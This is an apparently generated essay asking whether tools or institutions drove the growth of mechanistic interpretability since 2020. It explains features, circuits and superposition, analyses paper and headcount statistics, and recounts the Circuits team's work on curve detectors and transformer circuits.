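# The growth of mechanistic interpretability since 2020: did tools or institutions drive it?

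## What interpretability research is, and what the tools-or-institutions question asks

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of artificial intelligence research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining the computations inside it. Engineers design the training procedure, but the training itself sets the network's millions or billions of internal numbers. The people who built a network usually cannot say how it translates text, writes code or predicts the shape of a protein. Researchers look for parts of the network with an identifiable function, then test their account by changing those parts and checking whether the output changes as expected.

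The name also refers to the community that formed around this work after 2020. It has grown from a handful of people to hundreds, and now has laboratory teams, grants, training programmes and start-ups. It may have grown because researchers invented methods that let them work on previously inaccessible problems, or because organisations started paying people to work on problems that were already accessible. The answer matters to funders of other research on AI alignment (the effort to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend), who have to choose between funding a search for new methods and funding teams, courses and jobs.

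### Activations, features, circuits and superposition

Researchers do not fully agree on what counts as mechanistic interpretability. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions: the work has to deal with a network's internal parts, and it has to support claims about cause and effect, normally by intervening on those parts. This excludes testing a chatbot's answers or making a heat map of the words in a prompt that mattered most. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines the field by the question the researcher asks. Much of the older work was about why a model made one particular decision, whereas mechanistic work is about how the model solves a whole class of problems. One of the paper's examples is a small network that had learned to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 plus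 5 makes 2. A person might simply add and carry, but the network used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking signals into waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect.

A network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, performs a calculation on it and passes a new list to the next layer. The numbers that the network computes at one point for a particular input are its activations there, and researchers usually call one entry in the list a neuron. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, has one list for each word or word-fragment of the text, and every layer adds its own contribution to that list. The list at any depth is therefore the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far, so researchers can separate the contributions and study them one at a time. Barez and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is large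 whenever the current word is "blue" and near zero otherwise. If forcing the activation up or down also shifts the output towards or away from blue things, a researcher has good grounds for saying that the neuron stands for blue.

Blueness is then a feature, a property of the input that the network represents. Researchers usually take a feature to be a direction, meaning a fixed pattern across many entries of the list, so it need not sit in a single neuron. If French text raises the first entry by 2, lowers the second by 1 and leaves the third alone, the direction for "French" is (2, −1, 0). A researcher can measure how strongly that direction is present in a new input, or add more of it and see whether the model switches to French. On this view, the activations are roughly a sum of such directions, each multiplied by its strength for that input. It is still unclear how far this view holds.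 Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, wrote that nobody had yet found evidence of features that were not directions. Two years later, Barez and colleagues cited several counterexamples and treated the idea as a useful approximation.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues give the example of the induction circuit, which combines two attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. Suppose a story mentions "Marta Kowalska" on its first page and the model has just processed "Marta" again, many pages later. The head in the earlier layer has already written, at the position of "Kowalska", a record that the previous word was "Marta". The head in the later layer matches the current word to that record and copies "Kowalska" forward as the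 prediction. This is how a language model can continue a name that never appeared in its training data.

Many neurons are harder to interpret than the "blue" one. Bereska and Gavves give the example of a neuron that responds to images of both cats and cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has neurons by letting the features' directions overlap. For example, two neurons can represent three features whose directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron takes part in all three features, so it would be hard to interpret on its own.

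If only the feature along (1, 0) is present, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying the activations by a feature's direction, entry by entry, and adding the results gives the reading for that feature. The reading is 1 for the feature that is present and −0.5 for each of the others. A later step that replaces negative numbers with zero removes the two false readings, so recovery is perfect. If the feature along (−0.5, 0.87) is also present, the activations become (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which gives the right pair of features but at half strength. The trick therefore causes little error as long as features rarely occur together. Bereska and Gavves describe a toy model with the same arithmetic, in which two neurons stored more of five features as the features became rarer.

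Barez and colleagues stress that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, since neurons can respond to unrelated things even in networks with enough neurons to give each feature its own. But the hypothesis shaped much of the field's agenda. If single neurons are an unreliable guide to features, researchers need another way to split activations into features. Sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to do this, became the best-known attempt.

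### What counts as a tool, and what as an institution

A tool, here, is a method, a piece of software or a published artefact that lets researchers do what they could not do before. Examples are a trained sparse autoencoder available for download and a program that records a model's activations. An institution is a lasting arrangement that pays, trains, employs or publishes researchers, such as a laboratory team, a grant programme, a course, a company or a workshop. The tools-or-institutions question is whether a field's progress is held back more by missing methods or by missing organisations, money and jobs. Ideas count as neither tools nor institutions. The superposition hypothesis, for example, suggested what sort of tool to build, but it is not itself something researchers can run on a model.

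The definitions are hard to apply in a very common case. A programmer on a one-year grant writes a library for inspecting language models, and a few hundred people use it. The library is a tool and the grant programme is an institution, and it seems best to record both and then ask how much each depended on the other. If the programmer would have written the library anyway, unpaid or in some other job, the grant did little more than speed up the work. If a student with no grant or affiliation can use the library, its benefits reach well beyond the institution that paid for it. But the library still depends on that institution if it stops working after the grant ends because nobody is paid to fix the bugs.

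Cancer research in the 1980s had a real case of this kind. *The Molecular Biological Bandwagon in Cancer Research* (Fujimura, 1988), a sociological study based on interviews and laboratory observation, describes a group that made probes, pieces of DNA that help to locate a particular gene. Other laboratories asked for so many that one technician worked full-time on making and posting them. Eventually the group handed its stocks to the American Type Culture Collection, a non-profit repository, which supplied them to anyone for the cost of upkeep and shipping. The probes were tools that other laboratories already wanted, but it took an institution to make them available to everyone.

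### Dyson on tools, Ben-David and Collins on jobs

The best-known advocate of tools is the physicist Freeman Dyson. *Is Science Mostly Driven by Ideas or by Tools?* (Dyson, 2012), published in *Science*, argues that tools drive scientific revolutions as much as ideas do, or even more, according to the summary in Scientific American's *Chemistry and Biology*. Dyson was arguing against Thomas Kuhn, from whose book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) a generation had learned to think of revolutions as changes of concept. Dyson had held his view since at least 1996, the date of a similar statement quoted on MacTutor's *Freeman Dyson* page. By his own count, tools drove about twenty revolutions in the last five centuries and concepts drove seven. He reasons, in a passage that appears in *Transforming Technologies for Biology and Medicine in the 21st Century*, that a new concept explains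 old things in new ways, while a new tool reveals new things that need explaining.

The steam engine and the battery fit this pattern well. *Building on What We Have Learned*, an essay on the relations between science and technology, credits the two inventions with inspiring much of the scientific work that eventually led to thermodynamics and quantum electrodynamics, though it allows that the work may have had other causes too. Dyson's tally is less reliable because it depends on what counts as a revolution. He was also less one-sided than his slogans suggest. In a remark reproduced on the quotation site Quotewise, he grants that science needs both new concepts and new tools.

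The classic text on the institutional side is *Social factors in the origins of a new science* (1966), by the sociologists Ben-David and Collins. They compared Germany, France, Britain and the United States to explain why experimental psychology became a discipline when and where it did. They argue that the ideas had long been available in more than one country, but most places had no job for people who worked on them. In Germany, Wilhelm Wundt, who had trained as a physiologist, moved into philosophy and brought laboratory methods with him. He founded the first lasting psychological laboratory in Leipzig in 1879. Ben-David and Collins call such a move "role hybridization", in which a person brings the methods of one profession into a post in another and a new professional role results. Students could then train for that role, hold it, and train others. Where psychology was a sideline for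 people who already had another profession, those who worked on the same ideas had no successors.

Historians have objected to parts of this account. A defender of Dyson's view could also reply that Wundt brought laboratory technique with him, so the new role came with tools. But physiologists had used laboratory methods for decades before 1879 without founding a science of psychology, so the technique alone can hardly have been enough. The institutional view still has adherents. Linköping University's project *The origins of new disciplines in biology*, which follows 22 research areas over nearly two centuries, starts from the assumption that good ideas always outnumber the resources available to pursue them.

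Dyson, like Ben-David and Collins, was attacking the belief that ideas drive science. They were not arguing with each other, and neither text directly compares tools with institutions. Dyson contrasts tools with concepts but leaves out who paid for the tools. Ben-David and Collins contrast ideas with roles, without considering whether the people in those roles had anything new to work with.

### Fujimura's package

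Fujimura comes closer to doing so. American cancer research had ample institutional support before the mid-1970s, when federal agencies and charities had already put hundreds of millions of dollars into it. But researchers had no technique for testing theories of cancer at the level of molecules. In 1973, molecular biologists joined the DNA of two very different species, and by 1977 they could clone genes and sequence them efficiently. Even then, researchers did not rush to adopt the techniques, because tasks such as separating lengths of DNA in a centrifuge took "golden hands" and only specialists could make them work.

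Over the next few years, ordinary laboratories became able to buy what had previously required skill. New equipment did the separating, and companies sold enzymes by mail order. The first automated DNA synthesiser came out in 1981, and seven more reliable machines were on the market by 1984. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, a leading centre of molecular biology, published a manual of recipes in 1982. Fujimura calls techniques like these standardised, meaning that other laboratories can adopt them with little change and newcomers can use them without years of trial and error.

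Fujimura does not think the techniques were enough by themselves. They came with a theory that cancer begins when certain normal genes turn into cancer genes, or oncogenes. The theory gave molecular biologists a way to study human cancer, and it gave cancer researchers who used older methods a specific use for the new ones. She calls the combination of theory and techniques a package, and it appealed to scientists because it supplied "doable" problems. A problem was doable if the new techniques could address it, the laboratory already had the equipment or could get it cheaply, and the answer would satisfy the people whose approval counted. Having such problems mattered a great deal to scientists who could not expect another grant after five years without results.

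Funding soon followed. The National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, counted 54 oncogene projects worth $5.5 million in 1983 and 648 worth $103.2 million in 1987. Some of that rise may be relabelling, since the agency only created the category in 1983. But its funding in an older, broader category, genetic manipulation in cancer research, also grew about twelvefold, from $16.3 million in 1977 to $194.4 million in 1987. According to Fujimura, by 1984 researchers were joining mainly because so many others had.

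Fujimura describes how a standardised tool makes it easier for existing institutions to enter a field, and how their entry then attracts more tool-makers and money. Her account also implies that once this cycle starts, further growth can be explained without a new tool or institution. But she studied only one field, which succeeded, so her study cannot show how many equally well-packaged theories failed to spread.

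### Why shares may have no answer

If a field needs both tools and institutions, the natural question ("what share of the growth was due to each?") may not have an answer. A small piece of arithmetic shows why. Let T stand for the quality of a field's tools and I for the strength of its institutions, and suppose that whichever is smaller limits the output:

output = min(T, I)

With T = 2 and I = 6, output is 2. If T rises to 5, output also rises to 5, so better tools seem to explain all of the growth. But with I = 2, the same rise in T adds nothing, because there are too few people to use the better tools.

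Shares go wrong when both inputs improve. Let a field start with T = 2 and I = 2 and finish with both at 5, so that output goes from 2 to 5. If the tools improved first, that step added nothing and the later improvement in institutions added 3, and institutions get all the credit. If the institutions improved first, tools get all of it. The start and the finish are identical in the two histories, so no amount of staring at the totals will settle the matter. (If output were T + I, each input would have a definite share. The trouble comes from needing both.)

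Real fields don't follow this arithmetic strictly, and nobody has a unit for measuring T or I. The two also affect each other, because money pays people to build tools and a striking tool brings in money. Still, the arithmetic suggests asking which input was scarce at a given time, and evidence can answer that. The answer can change from one year to the next. In cancer research in 1970, large institutions already existed but tools were scarce.

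### Three tests

One way to find the scarce input is to look at what arrived just before the growth. Funding was probably scarce if a method lay unused for years until someone funded a team, whereas the method was probably scarce if well-funded teams made little headway until it appeared. Dates alone can mislead, because institutions are often a result of growth. The National Academies, the American scientific advisory bodies, describe in an appendix how a new discipline usually gains participants first, and how their numbers then justify new societies, journals and departments.

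Another test is whether people outside the institution could use the tool. If a laboratory releases a method and outsiders with little money produce good work with it, they needed the method rather than the laboratory's payroll. Fujimura's evidence is of this kind, since researchers far from Harvard, Stanford and the other places that had developed the DNA techniques could order the materials and get started. But a published method may still depend on an institution if it needs a large amount of computing power or access to a company's private model.

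The most informative cases are probably those in which the field lost one of its inputs, as when a grant programme closes or a prominent team drops a method that others still use. If work continues much as before, the lost input was not what limited it, at least by then. Such cases are uncommon, and they are not clean experiments because teams tend to abandon methods that have disappointed them. A later decline may therefore reflect disappointment with the method rather than the loss of the team.

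All three tests must account for a rival cause that is neither a tool nor an institution, the boom in language models. Sharkey and colleagues link the rise of mechanistic interpretability to the arrival of networks that generalised more impressively than their predecessors, such as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. More capable models are more interesting to study, and failing to understand them is more worrying. The boom could therefore have attracted researchers, funders and tool-builders at the same time, so that tools and institutions grew together without either causing the other's growth. Comparing the growth of interpretability with that of machine learning as a whole would test this. If the two grew at the same rate, the boom may be a sufficient explanation. Only if interpretability grew faster would there be extra growth for tools or institutions to explain.

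## How much the field grew, by papers and by people

Nobody keeps an official count of interpretability papers or of the people who write them. The available figures come from keyword searches, a list of organisations and the organisers of a workshop, and all have serious flaws. But they all indicate that the field grew several times over between 2022 and 2026, and faster than machine learning as a whole. It is much less certain whether it also outgrew research on language models.

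### A database search

For *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched the Web of Science, a large index of academic journals and conference proceedings, for the exact phrase "mechanistic interpretability". They found 3 publications from 2022, 9 from 2023 and 23 from 2024. For "explainable artificial intelligence", the older and much broader effort to give reasons for what AI systems do, they found 934, 1,274 and 1,963 for the same years. Publications with the newer phrase rose nearly eightfold in two years, while those on explainable AI roughly doubled. In 2024 there were still about 85 publications on explainable AI for each one on mechanistic interpretability.

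The count of 23 papers in 2024 is far too low, and Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain why. Many relevant papers never use the term "mechanistic interpretability", often because their authors don't know it. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka call this problem "exclusion". They call the opposite problem "broadness". Biologists, physicists and engineers also speak of mechanistic explanations, so a search can return papers unrelated to the insides of neural networks. Most results from PubMed, a medical database, were of this sort, such as a study of brain tumours that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of the disease. The Web of Science results included few irrelevant papers but missed many relevant ones.

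Much of the early work is missing from the database because it appeared only on blogs and forums. The logit lens, which turns a language model's activations at an intermediate layer into a provisional guess at the next word, began as a 2020 post on the forum LessWrong by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist. Anthropic's researchers published their 2022 demonstration of superposition on their own website. These omissions affect the measured growth rate as well as the total, because if researchers moved from blogs to journals and conferences between 2022 and 2024, the database would show growth even with no increase in research.

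The survey's figures are also not quite consistent. It gives the phrase's total in the database as 24 in April 2025, but the three yearly figures add up to 35. With numbers this small, it seems safest to conclude only that the term was rare in 2022 and spreading quickly by 2024.

### Papers at five conferences

Machine learning researchers publish mostly at conferences, so counting conference papers is a useful way to measure the field's growth. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) covers 80,814 papers accepted by five leading conferences between 2017 and 2025. The conferences are ACL (language), CVPR (computer vision), and ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS (machine learning in general). Khanbayov and Kurban used a program to pick out the phrases that best matched each paper, based on its title and any keywords its authors supplied, and merged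 different wordings of the same topic. They found 13 papers on mechanistic interpretability in 2023, 27 in 2024 and 100 in 2025.

The conferences were also growing quickly, so some rise in interpretability papers was inevitable. The table compares interpretability papers with all accepted papers and with papers that have a language-model keyword. The shares and growth rates are calculated from Khanbayov and Kurban's counts, which do not include a language-model figure for 2024.

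| Accepted papers at the five conferences | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Growth, 2023 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic interpretability | 13 | 27 | 100 | 7.7× |
| Language-model keyword | 944 | – | 3,720 | 3.9× |
| All papers | 12,121 | 14,399 | 19,800 | 1.6× |
| Interpretability as a share of all papers | 0.11% | 0.19% | 0.51% | 4.7× |
| Interpretability papers per 1,000 language-model papers | 14 | – | 27 | 2.0× |

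If interpretability had kept its 2023 share of all papers, it would have had about 21 papers in 2025. Growth in the total number of papers doesn't explain the other 79. Most of the rise came in the last year, when the number of interpretability papers grew by a factor of 3.7 and their share by a factor of 2.7.

The true numbers are certainly higher. Khanbayov and Kurban left out workshops, where new topics often appear first, and EMNLP, another large conference on language processing. Their program would also miss a paper on sparse autoencoders without the field's name in its title or keywords. These omissions would have little effect on the growth rate if the share of missing papers stayed constant, but there is no particular reason to think it did.

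Khanbayov and Kurban suggest that mechanistic interpretability could reach 300 to 500 papers a year by 2027. They base this partly on a method for spotting topics that are about to take off. It flags recent topics that have grown at least 2.5-fold in one of the last two years, appear at three or more of the five conferences and have between 5 and 300 papers a year. They tested the method by applying it to the data up to 2022. Of the 71 topics it flagged, 19 (27%) had at least tripled by 2025, compared with 30 (13.5%) of all 223 topics they followed. General "interpretability" was one of the 11 topics that tripled but were not flagged.

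Reaching even the bottom of the forecast range would mean tripling from 100 papers to 300 in two years instead of three. Based on the method's record alone, the chance of that is perhaps one in four. The odds may be better, since interpretability was growing faster in 2025 than the method requires. But the range is a rough projection and did not come from the test.

### What the language-model boom could explain

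Outgrowing accepted papers as a whole is easier than outgrowing language-model papers, because the total includes many research areas that ChatGPT and its successors affected only slightly. If interpretability had only kept pace with language-model papers, it would have grown from 13 papers in 2023 to 51 in 2025. The language-model boom could therefore account for about half of the 100 papers.

This estimate is very uncertain because it starts from a small number, 13. If the true figure for 2023 was 18 and the figure for 2025 is right, the boom could account for 71 papers.

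Khanbayov and Kurban think the boom did drive the growth. They argue that as companies and governments use larger models in medicine, law and national security, they have a more pressing need to know why a model gave a particular answer. They describe mechanistic interpretability as "sustained by that wave rather than being part of it". This is plausible, but they don't test it. A hospital that wants to know why a model recommended a treatment has no obvious reason to prefer an account of the model's circuits to an older method of explainable AI. Yet in the Web of Science, the number of mechanistic papers grew far faster than the number on explainable AI. More demand for explanations can't by itself account for that difference, although much of explainable AI concerns other kinds of model and so had less to gain from the boom.

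Other young topics grew just as fast. Between 2024 and 2025, papers on reasoning rose 4.6-fold, papers on retrieval-augmented generation (in which a model searches a collection of documents before answering) rose 4.4-fold, and papers on agents rose 4.3-fold. Khanbayov and Kurban chose these topics because they were growing fast, so the figures don't show how a typical topic grew. But they suggest that a new topic could quadruple in a year during the boom without sparse autoencoders or grants for alignment research. These topics presumably had their own tools and money, with much of the money coming from companies with products to sell.

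### Open models

The boom also gave researchers networks to study. To read or change a network's activations, researchers need access to the network itself, which a company doesn't provide if it only sells answers over the internet. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list eleven milestones in the field from 2020 to 2023, ten of which involved a particular model. Six of the ten used networks that anyone could download, including GPT-2 from OpenAI, BERT from Google, and the Pythia language models from the non-profit EleutherAI. The other four used small networks that researchers had trained for experiments, and none of the ten depended on a company's private model.

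A downloadable model fits the definition of a tool, but most of these models came from companies that had other purposes in mind, so it makes more sense to treat them as part of the boom. (Pythia is an exception, because EleutherAI trained it for research of this kind.)

Open models do not seem to have set off the growth, since GPT-2 had been available for about four years by 2023, when the five conferences accepted only 13 papers on the topic. Better open models followed, such as Meta's Llama 2 in 2023, and researchers soon studied how Llama 2 represents truth and whether it works internally in English when the prompt is in another language. These models gave people outside the large companies more interesting behaviour to study, which very likely attracted some of them to the field.

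The comparison with language-model papers accounts for only part of this effect. Open models also help people who study reasoning or fine-tuning, but much of that research can use a commercial model over the internet, and interpretability mostly can't. Some of the growth beyond 51 papers may therefore be due to open models.

### Relabelling

Some of the growth may be older work under a new name. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka give the example of probing, in which a researcher trains a simple classifier on a network's activations to test whether they contain certain information. Language researchers were doing this long before anyone called it mechanistic, and it now often counts as a mechanistic method. Academics had their own reasons for adopting the label, but the effect on the count depends on how many of them did.

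The effect could be large. If a quarter of the relevant papers used the term in 2023 and half did in 2025, the 13 papers from 2023 would represent 52, and the 100 from 2025 would represent 200. The underlying research would then have grown 3.8-fold, almost exactly as fast as language-model papers, leaving no extra growth to attribute to tools or institutions. Use of a fashionable term could plausibly double in two years.

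Some evidence counts against relabelling on that scale. Khanbayov and Kurban found no similar topic that shrank as mechanistic interpretability grew. Papers under the plain label "interpretability" also rose 4.4-fold from their 2022 level, so the new name did not simply replace the old one. But the relabelled papers could have come from dozens of small topics, where nobody would notice the loss. A better test would be to sample papers from each year and sort them by what the researchers did, regardless of what they called it.

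There is strong evidence that interpretability outgrew machine learning as a whole, because relabelling would have to account for nearly four-fifths of the 2025 papers to erase the difference in growth. Its lead over language-model research is only twofold, and small numbers, open models and relabelling could each explain much of it, so the evidence that interpretability outgrew that field is weak.

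### Workshop submissions in 2026

The best count for 2026 comes from the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop, which takes place alongside a larger conference. It received 143 submissions in 2024, 320 in 2025 and 801 in 2026, according to its programme chairs (Arditi, Arcuschin and Lee, 2026, *An analysis of AI-generated content at the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop*). The 2026 workshop took place only seven months after the previous one.

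AI systems wrote some of these papers. Arditi and colleagues report that they often read an abstract three times and still did not understand its claim. They rejected 59 submissions before review because the abstract was incomprehensible or the references were badly fabricated. Single-author papers rose from about 9% of papers in 2024 to 24% in 2026, and they contained more AI-generated text than average, as measured by the AI-text detector Pangram.

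A rough way to correct for low-effort papers is to exclude those with a single author. Submissions still rose 4.7 times, from about 130 in 2024 to about 610 in 2026. If one also removes every 2026 paper whose first author submitted more than one, at least 450 or so remain, more than three times the whole 2024 total. This filter is crude, because it removes some good papers and keeps AI-written ones that list several authors, but the results suggest that low-effort papers are not the main reason for the rise since 2024.

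Other fields had the same problem. NeurIPS (2026) ran the same detector on 969 submissions to its track for position papers, which argue for a point of view, and 28.2% got the maximum score for AI-generated text. Even careful researchers can now run experiments and write papers faster than they could in 2024. Some of the workshop's growth must come from papers in general taking less work to produce, but Arditi and colleagues do not try to estimate how much.

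The workshop's rules also changed. In 2024, the Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop (2024) refused papers that a peer-reviewed conference or journal had already accepted. The Mechanistic Interpretability Workshop's *Reminder* (2025) advertised an "expanded scope", and its *Mech Interp Workshop @ ICML 2026* (2026) invited papers that the main ICML conference had already accepted. More papers were therefore eligible in 2026 than in 2024. Some of the 801 will also appear in counts of conference papers, so adding the two together would count those papers twice.

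Interest in machine learning workshops was rising in general. ICML received about 150 workshop proposals in 2025 and 247 in 2026, a rise of roughly 65% (Neu and Paquette, *Announcing the ICML 2026 Workshops and Affinity Workshops*, 2026). Submissions to the interpretability workshop grew by 150% between its last two editions, although the number of proposals is a poor match for the number of papers sent to one workshop and gives only a rough background. The workshop was still small next to ICML itself, which received 23,918 submissions in 2026, about 30 for each one sent to the workshop (Heidelberg University, *ICML 2026*, 2026).

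### Headcounts

Counts of people are scarcer than counts of papers. In *Open Roles in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Olah, Carter and colleagues (April 2024) estimated that the field had "perhaps 50 full time positions". They were recruiting for Anthropic, whose interpretability team had 17 of those positions. The team had hired 10 people during 2023 and more in early 2024, so it probably had at most about seven members at the start of 2023, unless several people had left in the meantime.

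The most detailed public headcount dates from September 2025 and covers all of technical AI safety. Its compiler searched for organisations with Google and an AI research assistant, then estimated each one's staff from its website. The list has 70 entries and a stated total of 645 full-time equivalents, or FTEs (two half-time researchers make one FTE). Each entry has a founding year and a single label for its research field. The ten labelled "interpretability" add up to 122 FTEs, a little under a fifth of the total.

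| Founding year | Entries with the label "interpretability" | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Anthropic | 40 |
| 2022 | David Bau's group (12), Max Tegmark's group (5) | 17 |
| 2023 | Timaeus | 8 |
| 2024 | Goodfire (29), Transluce (15), Tilde (5), Guide Labs (4), Simplex (2), Decode Research (2) | 57 |

Nearly half of the FTEs are at organisations founded in 2024. The list has only one headcount per organisation, from 2025, so sorting it by founding year backdates all of the staff. The resulting totals of 40 people in 2021, 57 in 2022, 65 in 2023 and 122 after that therefore don't show how the field grew. Anthropic did not have 40 interpretability researchers in 2021, and its team had only 17 members in 2024. A founding year may also have little to do with when the interpretability work began. Tegmark, for instance, had been a professor at MIT for well over a decade by 2022.

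Giving each organization a single label causes a larger error. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs count as interpretability, while all 30 of Google DeepMind's count as miscellaneous safety research and all 15 of OpenAI's as language-model safety. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) lists interpretability as one of thirteen safety teams at Anthropic and one of seven at Google DeepMind, and OpenAI also has an interpretability team. The figure of 122 therefore includes some Anthropic staff who probably worked on other things and omits everyone at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, two of the field's largest employers. These errors partly cancel out, but there is no way to tell by how much.

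The total of 645 counts one organisation, Apart Research, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. This inflates the total but not the interpretability figure. An academic at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group in Berkeley, objected that the list gave the centre 10 FTEs when it had about 18. He also pointed out that the list covers only people at organisations that call themselves AI safety organisations. Many others do similar research at universities and companies that don't use the phrase.

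The number of full-time researchers appears to have more than doubled in 17 months, from 50 positions in April 2024 to 122 FTEs in September 2025. The comparison is loose because the two estimates come from different people who used different definitions. But the number almost certainly rose, since Goodfire and Transluce, both founded in 2024, account for 44 of the 122 FTEs.

These headcounts probably cover only a minority of the people in the field. Lee and Arcuschin Moreno report in *Workshop on Mechanistic Interpretability* that the 2025 workshop attracted more than 600 attendees. That is about five times the number of interpretability FTEs on the list, though some attendees presumably came out of curiosity. But the workshop also received 320 papers that year, and only two of the ten interpretability entries on the list are university groups. Much of the research must therefore have come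 from students, academics and unpaid newcomers whom the list leaves out. If institutions drove the growth in papers, universities and training programmes may have mattered at least as much as the laboratories and start-ups whose staff are easiest to count.

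## The circuits team at OpenAI and Anthropic, 2020 to 2022

By 2020, OpenAI was paying a handful of people to analyze an image-recognition network by hand. Chris Olah led them until he left to help found Anthropic in 2021. There he started again on language models, with almost entirely new colleagues. Researchers at both companies had salaries, computers and time, but no method that worked on the whole of a sizeable network. If institutional backing could make the field grow without a tool, the growth should have begun with these teams.

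### Ten neurons that detect curves

In 2018, Olah first tried to explain neurons by their weights, the trained numbers that set how strongly one neuron affects another. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues made three claims about neural networks that they called speculative. The first was that networks consist of features that people can understand. The second was that weights connect these features into circuits, which people can also understand. The third was that similar features and circuits form in different networks, even when the networks learn different tasks. The researchers admitted that their evidence for the third claim was anecdotal, because it rested on a few simple features that recurred in other vision networks.

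*Zoom In* opened the Circuits thread, a series of articles that ran in the web journal Distill until April 2021. The thread's introduction proposed going neuron by neuron through InceptionV1, a network that sorts photographs into categories. The network has around 10,000 neurons, few enough for a group to attempt this.

The team's most thoroughly studied example was a family of ten neurons in one layer that respond to curves. Each responds most strongly to curves at a different angle, and together they cover most angles. Nobody had trained the network to detect curves, so many researchers doubted that such neurons were really curve detectors.

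Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, tested whether certain neurons detect curves. They used a program that adjusts an image to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible, and it produced curves every time. When they rotated a photograph that excited one of the neurons, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the one tuned to the next angle started. Cammarata also sorted over 800 images by eye without knowing how strongly one of the neurons had responded to each. He looked at so many that he began to see after-images and could no longer tell whether the faintest curves were real.

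The images that excited the neuron most contained curves. But most of its responses were weak, and many of the images that caused them had no curve that Cammarata could see. Clear and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the neuron's activity when responses were weighted by strength. The team attributed the rest to faint curves that he had missed and to noisy images. This is plausible, because a closer analysis of some of those images revealed subtle curves.

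To find out how the network detects curves, the team looked at its weights. The previous layer has simpler curve detectors, and a 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each of them to each later detector. If both detectors respond most strongly to the same angle, the positive weights in the grid form the shape of the curve, so the later neuron fires when the earlier one detects short pieces of curve at the right places along the arc. If they respond most strongly to opposite angles, the weights are negative and the earlier neuron suppresses the later one. The weight patterns rotate with the angle, so anyone who understands one of the ten neurons more or less understands them all.

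The team then tested this explanation by building curve detectors from scratch. Olah wrote a small program that set about 50,000 weights without copying them from the trained network. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found that the handmade neurons responded to drawn curves much as the trained ones did, across a range of radii and angles. They performed less well on colours and textures.

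Cammarata and colleagues recall that the team expected to spend a week on the curve family but spent months. Olah built his first prototypes in mid-2018, and the article on the circuit came out in January 2021. Ten neurons are a thousandth of InceptionV1, so one person who spent a month on every ten would need about 83 years to finish the network. The team replied that a glance at a neuron family is usually enough to understand the basics, and the rotated copies do save a lot of work. But InceptionV1 was already old and small by 2020.

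### Why Olah needed a new name

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish this work from saliency maps, which mark the pixels that mattered most to a network's answer. In a photograph of a dog, a saliency map might highlight the head, but it would not show how the network recognised it.

The Circuits team traced that computation through four layers. Olah and colleagues describe one pathway for heads facing left and another for heads facing right, each suppressing the other. The pathways then meet in neurons that respond to a head facing either way. As this account predicts, the network misclassified animals that faced right when the team removed a detector for right-facing heads and necks.

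### The first sight of superposition

Progress was slow, and the network also mixed features together. One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. In the next layer, the network spreads its car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues called this superposition. It makes circuits especially hard to study, because if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, that single connection stands for 25 possible relationships.

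"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits," published in March 2020, suggested two ways to deal with neurons that respond to several unrelated features. Researchers could "unfold" a trained network so that each feature had its own neuron, or they could train networks that didn't mix features. Nobody had yet turned either idea into a tool that worked on a large network.

### What the team could analyse in a language model

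Anthropic's first major paper on interpretability has 25 authors, and Olah is the only one who was among the nine participants listed in the Distill thread. The author list also includes Dario Amodei, Tom Brown and Sam McCandlish, who were by then at Anthropic and were among the OpenAI colleagues *Zoom In* had thanked for their support.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) applied the approach to transformers. Academic researchers had already matched some attention heads to grammatical relationships, but the Anthropic team wanted a complete account of how a model turns its input into a prediction. The team began with the simplest models possible and left out the feed-forward layers, which in a normal transformer alternate with layers of attention heads and process the information at each position separately.

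A model with no layers at all can use only the current word to predict the next one. The best it can do is to learn which words tend to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". With one attention layer, and leaving out some technical details, the scores for each possible word after position i are:

scores(i) = U E t(i) + Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) · U V_h E t(j)

Here t(j) is the word at position j. E turns a word into a list of numbers, and U turns such a list into scores for the next word. A_h(i, j) is the share of head h's attention that goes from position i to position j, and V_h transforms the information the head moves.

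The formula is useful because it is a sum. The part before the plus sign is the model with no layers, and each head adds a contribution that researchers can study separately. They can describe each head with two tables covering every pair of words in the vocabulary. One shows which earlier words the head attends to from the current word, and the other shows which next words become more likely when the head attends to a given word.

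These tables can also explain mistakes. If a head attends to "keep" from both "in" and "at", and "keep" then makes both "mind" and "bay" more likely, the model gets better at completing "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" also become more likely, because the head cannot store all three words together. The team found many such errors. The tables are also very large, since a vocabulary of 50,000 words gives a table with 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues concluded that they understood the algorithm, but that nobody could hold the whole model in mind at once.

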